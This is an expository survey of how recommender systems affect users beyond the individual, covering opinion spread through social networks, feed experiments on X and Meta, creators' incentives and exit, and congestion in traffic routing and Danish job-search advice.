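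A later experiment tested whether what people see changes what they think. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, published in 2025, describes two recommenders built by pruning and rewiring YouTube's network of recommendations. Participants watched up to five videos in a session, choosing each next video from four options. In the slanted version, most options came from the same political side as the last video, while the balanced version offered two from each side. The slanted version did little to polarise participants, which is evidence against a quick effect, but the exposure was too short to rule out a slow one.

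### From one person to the next

The models so far treat each user as if nobody else existed. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, named after Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, adds other people. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, give each user i two opinions. The *innate* opinion s_i is what the user would think with no outside influence, and it never changes. The *expressed* opinion z_i is what the user currently says. At each step, the user averages the innate opinion with the expressed opinions of friends:

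z_i = (s_i + Σ w_ij z_j) / (1 + Σ w_ij)

The weight w_ij measures how much users i and j interact, and the sums run over all of i's friends.

Suppose two users are friends, the weight between them is 1, and their innate opinions are 1 and 0. They start by expressing those opinions. The rule then becomes z_1 = (1 + z_2)/2 for the first user and z_2 = z_1/2 for the second. Their expressed opinions move to 0.5 and 0.5, then 0.75 and 0.25, then 0.625 and 0.375, and eventually settle at 2/3 and 1/3. The users still disagree, although each has moved a third of the way towards the other's innate opinion.

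Now suppose the first user's innate opinion had started at 0.7 and recommendations had raised it to 1. The standard model treats innate opinions as fixed, but letting one shift is a simple way to represent a lasting change in one person.

| | Innate opinion before | Innate opinion after | Settled opinion before | Settled opinion after | Change in settled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0.7 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.67 | +0.2 |
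| Second user | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.33 | +0.1 |

The second user's opinion rises by 0.1 although the system recommended nothing to that user. This is a third of the total change, and per-user optimisation would not count it.

The effect can also reach people the first user has never met. If a third user knows only the second, again with a weight of 1, the same rise of 0.3 in the first user's innate opinion raises the settled opinions of the first, second and third users by 0.1875, 0.075 and 0.0375.

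These effects last because the recommendations changed an innate opinion, which keeps influencing the average at every step. If they changed only what the first user said for a day, both users' opinions would gradually return to where they were. The model also assumes that people always move towards their friends' opinions. But contact with an opponent may harden someone's views, and the same change could shift one friend's opinion by 0.1 and another's by −0.1.

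### When the recommender changes who hears whom

A ranking system also changes the weights, because moving a friend's posts up the feed increases that friend's influence. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, a 2023 study based on volunteers' feeds, found that the system amplified posts from far-left friends by 22% for 51 far-left participants, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 43%. The system also appeared to show them fewer posts from right-leaning friends, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

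Showing users less that they disagree with can eventually increase disagreement, as the two-user example shows. Chitra and Musco measure disagreement by multiplying each weight by the square of the difference between the two friends' opinions. With innate opinions of 1 and 0 and a weight of 1, the settled opinions differ by 1/3, so disagreement is 0.11. Suppose a platform halves the weight so that its users see less that they disagree with. Disagreement immediately falls to 0.056. But the users now influence each other less, and their opinions drift apart to 0.75 and 0.25. Disagreement then rises to 0.125, above the original 0.11.

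Chitra and Musco studied the same process in networks of real users. They added a *network administrator*, who represents the platform. In each round, the users' opinions settle, and the administrator adjusts the weights to reduce disagreement. The administrator can change the weights only by a limited amount and must keep each user's total the same, so weight taken from one friend goes to another. They ran the model on a Twitter network of 548 users discussing an election in Delhi and a Reddit network of 556 users of a politics forum.

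When the administrator could change the weights by up to half, measured as an overall distance between the old and new networks, polarisation (the sum of squared distances from the average opinion) rose about 60-fold on the Twitter network and 700-fold on the Reddit network. At that limit and lower ones, disagreement also rose on the Reddit network, even though the administrator's goal was to reduce it.

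These factors are large partly because the networks began close to consensus. Chitra and Musco explain the sensitivity with an idealised network of two equal groups whose innate opinions are 1 and −1. If each person has an average of k ties to the other group, polarisation as a share of its maximum is about

1 / (1 + 2k)²

It is 0.2% of the maximum with ten such ties per person and 11% with one, or 49 times as much. The number of ties within each group makes no difference. A few ties across the divide keep the groups close together, so a platform that removes them can have a large effect while leaving most of the network unchanged.

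A small change to the administrator's objective prevented most of the rise in polarisation and increased disagreement by no more than 5%. The results should be read as a warning about the mechanism rather than a forecast for Twitter or Reddit, because Chitra and Musco never observed anyone's opinion changing. They estimated opinions from the tone of users' posts, then used the model to infer the users' innate opinions.

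Platforms also suggest new connections, often between people who already have many friends in common. In the model in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization* (2021), such connections produce tight communities with few ties between them, which increases polarisation even when the system ignores opinions. Connecting people from different parts of the network makes opinions more moderate overall if some people shift towards the views of outsiders they meet and others shift away.

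*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) models two rules for forming new ties. Under the first, people can connect with anyone who shares their opinion, and under the second, only with friends of friends. The second rule, which resembles the suggestions on Facebook and LinkedIn, produced more polarisation and broke the network into many small pieces instead of the usual two. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) models new ties based on both similar opinions and shared connections. Relying strongly on similar opinions left a wider spread of opinion, whereas relying on shared connections produced more fragments and pushed opinion towards one side. A platform that stopped using opinions to suggest friends could therefore still divide its users.

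A suggested link can also have effects long after someone accepts it. Curmei gives the example of a researcher who usually finds papers through the citations of colleagues. One recommended paper from outside that circle introduces the researcher to new authors, whose citations lead to more papers. These later connections look natural, although they would not have formed without the recommendation. Counting only the links a system suggested will therefore underestimate its influence. Comparing recommended links with "natural" ones will not correct the error, because the recommendations have altered both.

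The effect of seeing more content can also be mistaken for an effect of better matching. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), simulated users run by language models became more polarised when a recommender operated than when they heard only from their neighbours. The recommender also showed them more posts. When the number of posts was the same in both conditions, the difference shrank but did not disappear, so part of the original effect came from the volume of content.

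### Recommenders that take friends into account

Showing each person a more varied feed may do little if friends pass opinions on. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that users who talk mostly to like-minded people can drift away from other groups even when each of them sees diverse content. They argue for recommenders that model the social network as well as the user.

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) presents a recommender that takes each user's social network into account. In the paper's extended Friedkin–Johnsen model, users respond to friends and to recommended creators, while creators adjust to their audiences. For each user, the system considers everybody who can influence that user within d steps through the network. A small d keeps recommendations close to the user's own opinion. This increases satisfaction,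 which the model defines as closeness between the user's opinion and the content, but also produces more separate clusters of opinion. A larger d reduces the clustering but lowers satisfaction somewhat.

To get the same result, a platform would need to know each user's opinion and who influences whom, including away from the platform. The model also assumes that satisfaction depends on agreement and that people's opinions move towards those they hear. If some users react against opposing views, a wider d might drive them further away. The results come from simulation, so the system's effect on real friendships and opinions is unknown.

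A platform could also steer a person through their friends. *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks* (Pan, Bi and colleagues, 2024) proposes showing an item to a target user's friends so that the target becomes more likely to choose it. The method is meant to widen the target's interests without showing them a run of unwelcome recommendations. However, it shifts part of the burden to the friends, who may see an item they like less in place of a better one. Pan and colleagues include this burden in their calculation and try to limit it.

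The method depends on estimating how much friends influence one another, which is difficult because friends also resemble one another. If Maya and a friend both watch a romance, one may have persuaded the other, or they may both like romances. Pan and colleagues assume that the recorded features of users and items account for such similarities. They tested the method on partly simulated data from three real datasets, where the strength of influence was easier to know than on a live platform.

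### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers can directly measure how recommendations affect attitudes by changing what randomly chosen people see. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this changed the political content users saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related work found no effect from exposure to like-minded sources on Facebook.

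Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, suspected that those changes were too broad, since a chronological feed may contain as much hostility as a ranked one. In the summer of 2024, they recruited US Democrats and Republicans who used X and saw at least some political posts, and 1,256 people completed the study. A browser extension reordered participants' feeds as they loaded, so the researchers did not need X's help. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them.

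After three days with no changes, the extension ran for a week. In one trial of 727 people, it moved flagged posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other trial, of 529 people, it added flagged posts from other participants' feeds. Each trial had a control group whose feeds were left unchanged. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
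|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth the day after the trial | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval for warmth | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of rising hostility between US parties. That is a lot for one week, but both intervals come close to zero, and the study did not test whether the change lasted. People who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, though not in the survey afterwards. Likes, reposts and time on the site did not change significantly. This suggests a platform could show less hostility with little loss of engagement, but the study was too small to rule out a modest drop.

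The results don't show that X's own ranking makes people more hostile. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts drew no more than milder ones. A system that ranked by engagement would therefore probably favour political posts in general, including hostile ones.

In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested X's existing ranking by randomly assigning 4,965 active US users to the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on separately from that of turning it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

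| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility towards the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

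All the effects of turning the ranking on were statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of turning it off were. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The ranked feed contained more political posts, especially conservative ones, and 58% fewer posts from news organisations.

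Changes in which accounts people follow may explain why turning the ranking off did not reverse its effects. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from those accounts also appear in a chronological feed, so some of the ranking's influence remains after a user turns it off. In the smaller group who let the researchers record their feeds, switching to the ranked feed raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed by 9 percentage points.

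This may explain the null result at Meta, where participants who moved to a chronological feed kept the friends and pages they had added while using the ranked one. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ from those who had not. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits made little difference, but Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out differences in personality. The political direction of the effect may also be specific to X in 2023.

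The two experiments on X changed different things, which may explain why their results on hostility between parties seem to conflict. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one kind of post, while Gauthier and colleagues compared two ordinary feeds, each with its own mix of hostile and harmless content. Ranking can therefore affect hostility even if switching between a platform's existing feeds does not.

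The attitude results from Meta and from both experiments on X cover only the people whose feeds the researchers changed. Participants may have argued less with friends or reposted different things, but nobody surveyed those friends, and comparing randomly assigned individuals cannot measure effects that spread between them. In the two-user example, such an experiment would try to measure the first user's rise of 0.2 but not the second user's 0.1.

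## How creators respond and change what everyone is offered

Recommendations also affect third parties by changing what creators make. A video maker whose clips gain exposure has a reason to make more like them, while one whose clips go unseen may switch topics or quit. Either response changes what the system can offer every user, including people who never saw the clips. This loop is slower than those involving clicks and opinions, because creators need time to notice what succeeds and to make new work.

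### A creator who leaves

Boutilier and colleagues illustrate the problem with two creators, here called Ana and Ben, and eight users. Five users are closer in taste to Ana and three to Ben, but one of Ana's five likes Ben almost as much. Each user makes one request per period, and a creator who attracts fewer than four users in a period leaves the platform.

Boutilier and colleagues don't quantify how much users benefit, so these values are illustrative. Suppose a user gets a benefit of 1 from a preferred creator, the nearly indifferent user gets 0.9 from Ben, and other users left with the wrong creator get 0.2.

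| | Per-user matching, first period | Per-user matching, later periods | One user moved to Ben, every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's viewers | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Ben's viewers | 3 | Ben has left | 4 |
| Calculation | 8 × 1 | 5 × 1 + 3 × 0.2 | 7 × 1 + 0.9 |
| **Total value** | **8** | **5.6** | **7.9** |

Per-user matching is ahead by 0.1 in the first period and behind by 2.3 in every later one. After two periods its total is 13.6, compared with 15.8 for the alternative. The system's estimates of users' tastes were correct throughout. After Ben leaves, Ana is the best available match for all eight users, so comparing each recommendation with the current catalogue would reveal no mistake.

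Moving one user leaves that user 0.1 worse off per period and Ben's three users 0.8 better off each. The total would be higher after the move even if the moved user got nothing from Ben, at 7 instead of 5.6. Whether such a sacrifice is acceptable therefore depends on the social welfare function, the rule for weighing one person's loss against other people's gains. Ana also loses a viewer, which leaves both creators with exactly the four they need, so a creator leaves if one user skips a period. A planner would want a margin of safety, but eight users are too few to provide one for two such creators.

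Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that the example is unrealistic. It assumes that knowledge is perfect, tastes are fixed, creators follow one simple rule, and nobody can move to a rival platform.

### Planning matches to keep creators

Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, developed a method for doing this with many creators. In simplified form, the planner chooses matches to maximise

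V_1 + … + V_n

on the condition that every creator c who receives any matches receives at least ν_c of them, where ν_c is the audience that creator needs in order to stay. The planner therefore decides which creators to keep and how to share users among them at the same time. Finding the exact best answer is impractical for large platforms, so Mladenov and colleagues first solve an easier version in which the planner can "partly" keep a creator, then round the result to a yes or no for each one.

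They compared this method, called constrained matching, with per-user matching in simulations. In the table, welfare falls as the distance between users' requests and the creators they get grows, and the best possible score is 0.

| Simulated tastes | Method | Average welfare | Creators who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly across topics | Per-user matching | −2.41 | 43.8 |
| Spread evenly across topics | Constrained matching | −1.23 | 48.0 |
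| Some topics popular, others niche | Per-user matching | −5.68 | 34.4 |
| Some topics popular, others niche | Constrained matching | −3.40 | 42.0 |

Constrained matching also kept more creators and raised average welfare in larger simulations based on film ratings and Twitter follows. Its objective included only users' welfare, and it kept the additional creators because users were better off with them, as in Ben's case.

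However, some of the best-off users lost out. In one of the paper's small examples, the plan with the highest total makes one user lose eight times as much as the total gains. The planner can limit such losses by adding a penalty for the largest one, though this lowers the total somewhat. Losses are also smaller when users get several recommendations and care less about the later ones, because the planner can use the later ones to support creators. When the importance of later recommendations fell most steeply in Mladenov and colleagues' tests, about 47 creators stayed, compared with 34 when every recommendation counted equally.

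The method requires the platform to know what users want and how large an audience each creator needs. Creators in the model can only stay or leave. They cannot change topic, lower their quality or threaten to leave in order to get more exposure, and no new creators arrive to fill a gap.

A platform might support creators in this way for its own profit. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that earns money from advertising. Its most profitable policy includes recommending some content that viewers would be better off skipping, because the exposure encourages creators to produce more and the extra content attracts more attention. This holds even when the platform has complete information. But the result differs from what would be best for viewers, partly because the platform cannot turn all of their enjoyment into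 advertising revenue when it does not know exactly what they value.

### Creators who choose what to make

Creators who stay can also change what they offer. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) treats this as a game in which each creator tries to reach as many users as possible. In an example adapted from the paper, Ana can make a quiz or a documentary, while Ben can make only a comedy sketch. The numbers show how satisfied each of three users would be with each item.

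| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's quiz | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Ana's documentary | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Ben's sketch | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The system shows each user the more satisfying of the two items. If Ana makes the documentary, she reaches only user 3, and the users' total satisfaction is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6. If she makes the quiz, she reaches users 2 and 3, but the total falls to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0. Ana makes the quiz to maximise her exposure. User 3 watches it only because the sketch is even worse, but that view adds as much to her exposure as one from a delighted user.

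Ana and Ben at least reach an equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone. In other games the creators never settle. Suppose two creators can each make any of three items:

| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Item 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Item 2 wins two of the three users when it competes with item 1, item 3 does the same against item 2, and item 1 does the same against item 3. Whichever item one creator makes, the other can make one that wins more users, as in rock, paper, scissors.

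Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz proved that the problem extends beyond systems that always show the best item. They set four fairness conditions. The system must never show an item that has no value for the user, must give equally good items an equal chance, must give the best item a higher chance than the rest, and must set one user's chances regardless of which other users exist. No system that meets these conditions and always shows something can guarantee a *pure equilibrium*, in which every creator settles on a single item.

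The proposed solution draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each request, then picks at random among the items whose satisfaction score for that user is at least that number. If no item qualifies, the user sees nothing. Ana now does better with the documentary, which reaches an expected 1.6 users, than with the quiz, which reaches 0.7. The users' total is 2.145, up from 2.0 but well below the 2.6 they would get if Ana made the documentary and the system always showed the best item. This rule always has a pure equilibrium, and creators who keep making changes that benefit them will reach one.

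Showing nothing makes sense for advertisements inside an app, where a user loses little by not seeing one. It is harder to justify when people have opened the app to see recommendations. If users get nothing from an empty space, the equilibrium can fall arbitrarily far below the best possible outcome, as it can under the rule that always shows the best item.

### When creators converge and when they specialise

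Ana had only two options, whereas real creators can adjust their work in many small ways. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, let each creator choose any item vector of a fixed length. The system then shows item i to user u with probability

exp(s(u,i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(u,j)/τ)

where s(u,i) is the score, the sum runs over all items, and τ sets how evenly the system spreads exposure. When τ is close to 0, the highest-scoring item gets nearly all of it. When τ is large, every item has a similar chance, as it would in a system that explores a great deal.

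A small example shows why τ affects what creators make. Suppose half of the users have the vector (1, 0) and the other half have (0, 1). One creator specialises in each group, and a third makes generalist content with the vector (0.71, 0.71). Users score their own group's specialist at 1, the generalist at 0.71 and the other specialist at 0.

| τ | Each specialist's share of exposure | Generalist's share |
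|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 5% |
| 1 | 32% | 35% |

The generalist is everyone's second choice, so it gets almost no exposure when τ is low. When τ is high, a respectable score with everyone brings more exposure than a top score with half of the users. Hron and colleagues proved that if τ is high enough and all creators make content aimed at the average user, none can gain more than a tiny amount by changing. Low values of τ lead to specialisation. When they computed equilibria for recommenders trained on film and music data, the variety of content again depended strongly on τ.

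Showing items at random corrects a system's mistakes about existing items, but in this model it also rewards creators for making blander ones, which complicates the case for exploration. τ does not correspond exactly to exploration, because it also represents other reasons why lower-ranked items get some attention, such as users scrolling down the page.

The model always has a *mixed equilibrium*, in which creators vary what they make at random or divide their time among several kinds of content, but it may have no pure one. Hron and colleagues propose that platforms compute the likely equilibria before launching a new algorithm, to see what kind of content it would encourage. The method assumes that creators know how the system scores their work and can control the result. Even professional video makers fit this assumption only roughly, since they have detailed audience statistics but must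 learn by trial and error.

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models a recommender that always shows users the top item, and adds the cost of making it. Creators choose an item's genre, which is the direction of its vector, and its quality, which is the vector's length. An item's cost is that length raised to the power β, so costs rise faster with quality when β is higher.

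Suppose two users have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). An item that scores 1 with only one of them has length 1 and costs 1. An item that scores 1 with both is the vector (1, 1), whose length is √2, so it costs 2^(β/2).

| β | Cost of two specialised items | Cost of one item that serves both users equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

Serving both users with one item is cheaper than making a separate item for each when β is below 2, and more expensive when β is above 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that in this case an equilibrium with a single genre exists exactly when β is at most 2. More generally, whether creators specialise depends on how much users' tastes differ and how costs rise, but not on the number of creators. Above the threshold, creators' choices spread over infinitely many blends of the two tastes rather than dividing into two groups.

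When all creators make the same genre, they compete on quality until their expected profit is zero. Creators who specialise in different genres face less competition within each one and can make a profit. This may help them stay on the platform, but it also puts them under less pressure to improve.

### Learning what creators need

Constrained matching requires the platform to know how creators behave. Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, built a recommender called EcoAgent that learns this from experience. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a decision rule to maximise reward added up over time. The reward for each recommendation is

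(1 − λ) × user's benefit + λ × creator's uplift

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight creators get. The *uplift* is the difference between the creator's predicted future satisfaction with this recommendation and without it. To avoid calculating the effect on every creator each time, Zhan and colleagues assume that creators who are passed over do not care who was chosen instead.

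EcoAgent was tested in simulations with 50 users and 10 creators, who could make more content, change topics or leave. In the main version, each additional recommendation mattered less to a creator who had already received many. Recommendations therefore helped struggling creators most, so EcoAgent promoted them. When λ, the weight given to creators, was no more than about 0.6, creators did better and users lost little. At some settings, both groups did better than under a system that considered only users. With λ close to 1, users did noticeably worse.

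The benefits disappeared when every recommendation was worth the same to every creator, because the uplift no longer identified those close to leaving. In another version, EcoAgent favoured a group of creators who gained more satisfaction per recommendation, which increased creators' total reward but left fewer of them on the platform. Adding creators' total satisfaction to the objective, rather than how many stay, does not guarantee users a wider choice. Zhan and colleagues suggest basing the uplift on the probability of staying instead.

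Platforms can also tell creators what users want. A creator sees only the reactions of an existing audience, while the platform has data on all its users. Suppose a cook's videos produce 50 units of user satisfaction. Gardening videos by the same cook would produce 80, but the cook expects only 30 and so never makes one. The same thing happens when a recommender underestimates item B and never shows it, except that here the creator makes the wrong estimate.

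In *Content Prompting* (Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier, 2023), the platform suggests a topic to a creator and promises a minimum audience for it. A creator who doubts the platform may first need to see it make accurate predictions about familiar content. One who doubts their own ability may need an intermediate step, such as making snorkelling videos before scuba videos. The platform also has to coordinate its suggestions. If two creators would each be better at the other's topic, moving them one at a time temporarily leaves both on one topic and nobody on the other.

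In simulations with 20 possible types of content, prompting raised users' average benefit over time by 10.7% on invented data and 3.5% on data from film ratings, compared with the best system that adjusted its matches as creators moved but gave no prompts. With 10 types, the gains were 5.8% and 3.3%. Results varied widely, and some cases showed little improvement. With 50 types of content, 10 creators and 100 users, the software had not found a usable plan after 12 hours.

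These papers give no evidence from a live platform for any of the three methods. The researchers also wrote the rules for how creators behave in each simulation, so the gains show what a planner could achieve if real creators followed similar rules.

### Evidence from real platforms

Creators adapt to algorithms. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite reporting that musicians have changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment rules. Hron and colleagues point to search engine optimisation, an industry that adapts web pages to changes in search rankings. The Spotify example shows why the effect of recommendations alone is difficult to measure, since musicians were also responding to how the company paid them.

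In 2018, Facebook changed its main feed to give more weight to posts likely to start exchanges between people. The company said it wanted to encourage "meaningful social interactions". The journalists Hagey and Horwitz reported in 2021, as summarised by Hron and colleagues, that Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, had warned that the update was boosting junk and divisive content. The update also reportedly led to more negative political messaging in Poland.

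Peretti complained about what the feed promoted. A publisher who notices such a change has a reason to make more divisive content, but the complaint does not show that BuzzFeed or anyone else did. The Polish report is closer to evidence that supply changed, because it concerns the messages themselves. But political messaging can become more negative for many reasons, and this brief account includes no comparison with what would have happened without the update.

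Users could also see more harmful content without creators changing what they post. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a feedback loop between users' behaviour and the visibility of posts. Giving more weight to likes or reshares increases the spread of misinformation in their model. *Crowding Out the Truth?*, a working paper on the same kind of loop, finds a trade-off between engagement and users' welfare. If users see more divisive posts after a ranking change, the cause may therefore be that the system shows them more of what creators were already making, that creators have changed what they make, or both.

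Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research has paid too little attention to how feeds affect the supply of information. Ranking rewards some messages, and people who post learn what spreads, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. Clementson calls the feed a "selection environment" that favours some messages over others, as a habitat favours some traits. On this view, ranking could seriously harm the supply of information even if experiments find that a ranked feed has little immediate effect on people's beliefs.

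AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers reduced more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months. They found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarisation. But these users are a tiny part of the platforms' audience, so publishers had almost no reason to change what they made. The experiment is therefore evidence against a quick effect on readers, but it provides little evidence about supply and cannot support Clementson's argument.

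A difference in exposure does not show that creators responded to it. News organisations might respond to their low exposure in X's ranked feed by posting less or by imitating the accounts that do better, but the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues did not measure whether they did.

Creators may also learn from their audiences what spreads. On several platforms, including some where no algorithm ranks the feed, users' posts linking to lower-quality news get more engagement on average than the same users' posts linking to higher-quality news. A publisher chasing engagement would therefore have some reason to lower its standards with or without a ranking algorithm. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would need to follow the same publishers before and after a change in the algorithm and compare them with similar publishers whose audiences were mostly elsewhere. They would also need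 to include publishers that closed or left the platform, since a sample of survivors would miss creators like Ben.

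## What happens when many users are sent to the same scarce thing

Congestion is the loss of value when a system sends many users to the same limited thing. In the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2019, the computer scientist Michael Jordan gave the example of an app that recommends a route to the airport. The app saves each user time and does no harm when few people use it, but with many users it can send them all down the same road and cause a traffic jam.

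Congestion can occur even if nobody's tastes change and creators make nothing new. A navigation app can have accurate data on every driver's destination and the current traffic, and its advice can still become bad once enough drivers follow it.

### Two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou analysed a case of this kind in 1920. Suppose 100 drivers can each choose between two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 0.6 minutes for every driver on it, so it takes 30 minutes with 50 drivers and 60 with all 100.

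An app that advises each driver separately always recommends the narrow road, because it is never slower than the wide one. All 100 drivers take it, and the trip takes 60 minutes. If x drivers take the narrow road, the average time is

[60(100 − x) + 0.6x²] / 100

This is lowest at x = 50, when half of the drivers take 60 minutes, half take 30, and the average is 45.

Suppose 50 drivers are already on the narrow road and one more joins them. The newcomer's trip falls from 60 minutes to 30.6, a saving of 29.4 minutes. Each of the other 50 loses 0.6 minutes, a total externality of 30 minutes.

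Splitting drivers evenly makes nobody worse off than sending everyone down the narrow road, since those on the wide road spend 60 minutes either way. But each driver on the wide road could save almost half an hour by ignoring the app and taking the narrow one. Rotating drivers between the roads would give each an average of 45 minutes, although on any given day those on the wide road would still save time by switching.

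An app used by a small share of the drivers has less reason to try to reduce congestion. If 30 of the 100 drivers use it and it sends them all to the wide road, the other 70 finish in 42 minutes instead of 60, but the app's own users gain nothing.

The *price of anarchy* measures how much is lost when people choose for themselves. It is the average travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest average a planner could achieve. For Pigou's two roads, it is 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that this is the highest ratio possible on any road network if delays rise in a straight line with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of it.

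The ratio can be higher when delays rise more steeply. Suppose travel time on the narrow road rises with the fourth power of its traffic, as in a formula that traffic engineers often use, and still reaches 60 minutes with 100 drivers. The best plan puts about 67 drivers on that road. The average trip then takes 28 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 2.15.

We can't tell from the price of anarchy whether an app makes traffic better or worse, because drivers without an app may not be at an equilibrium. If only half of Pigou's drivers had known about the narrow road, the average trip would have taken 45 minutes. An app that told the other half about it would raise the average to 60. Each driver who already knew would lose 30 minutes, and the rest would gain nothing. On other networks, uninformed drivers might spread themselves so badly that accurate advice would help.

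### Routes and venues in cities

Simulations of real cities give mixed results. *The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) summarises several of them. In one simulation of Google Maps in Salt Lake City, navigation cut travel time by 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7% on average. In a simulation of Milan, emissions rose when very few or very many drivers used navigation services, and fell when about half did.

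A third simulation tested routes meant to reduce emissions. When many drivers followed them in heavy traffic, emissions of nitrogen oxides fell by 13%, but travel times rose by 28%. People's exposure to the gases also rose by 20%, because more of the traffic went through the city centre, and the people there may never have used the app.

Mauro and colleagues simulated apps that recommend places to visit, using records from New York and Tokyo. Their method resembled that of Barlacchi and colleagues' shopping simulations, except that each simulated person went to the same type of venue, such as a restaurant, as the real person had. As in the shopping simulations, individuals visited a wider variety of places, but visits overall became more concentrated. Much of the added variety came from venues that were already popular.

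A recommender that sends many users to the same venues could cause crowding, but Mauro and colleagues measured how visits were distributed, not whether venues filled up. They also report that researchers outside the platforms had not yet been able to test the effects of such systems by experiment, because only the companies can observe the whole feedback loop.

### Job advice that stops working as more people get it

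The clearest experimental evidence of congestion comes from the Danish labour market. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) tested advice on the official website that everyone receiving unemployment benefits had to visit at least once a week. The experiment began in March 2019 and covered 92,098 people.

One group saw the number of vacancies near them in the occupations they had listed. A second group saw up to three alternative occupations, which the software chose from those that earlier job seekers leaving the same occupation had most often moved into. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the website.

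The researchers also varied how many people in each area got advice. They randomly assigned Denmark's 98 municipalities to three groups: in 10 nobody received advice, in 44 each person had a 60% chance of receiving it, and in the other 44 each had a 90% chance. Since people also look for work in neighbouring municipalities, the researchers used the share of job seekers with advice across a person's own municipality and those bordering it. That share ranged from 10% to 91%.

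The table shows how many more hours people given advice worked over the following year than the control group in the same kind of area. The average for everyone in the study was 779 hours.

| Advice | Up to 50% of job seekers advised | 50% to 75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative occupations | +76 | +3 | −13 |
| Number of vacancies | +73 | +20 | −6 |
| Both | +52 | +4 | −10 |

Earnings followed the same pattern. Either type on its own raised earnings by about 8.5% in the areas with the least advice, but there was no gain in the areas with the most.

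Job applications suggest why. Where few people received advice, they applied to occupations with fewer applicants per vacancy than those the control group chose. As the share receiving advice rose, this advantage shrank and then reversed, because people with similar profiles had received similar suggestions and so competed with each other. The control group was not harmed and may have gained slightly from less competition in the occupations that others had turned away from.

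One of the paper's models assumes that the effects of advice change linearly with the share of job seekers who get it. Its estimates imply that the average gain across all job seekers, advised or not, peaks at about 22 hours a year when 45% have advice and falls to zero at around 90%. The peak is uncertain because the estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the earnings gain for alternative occupations in the least-advised areas runs from about 3% to 14%.

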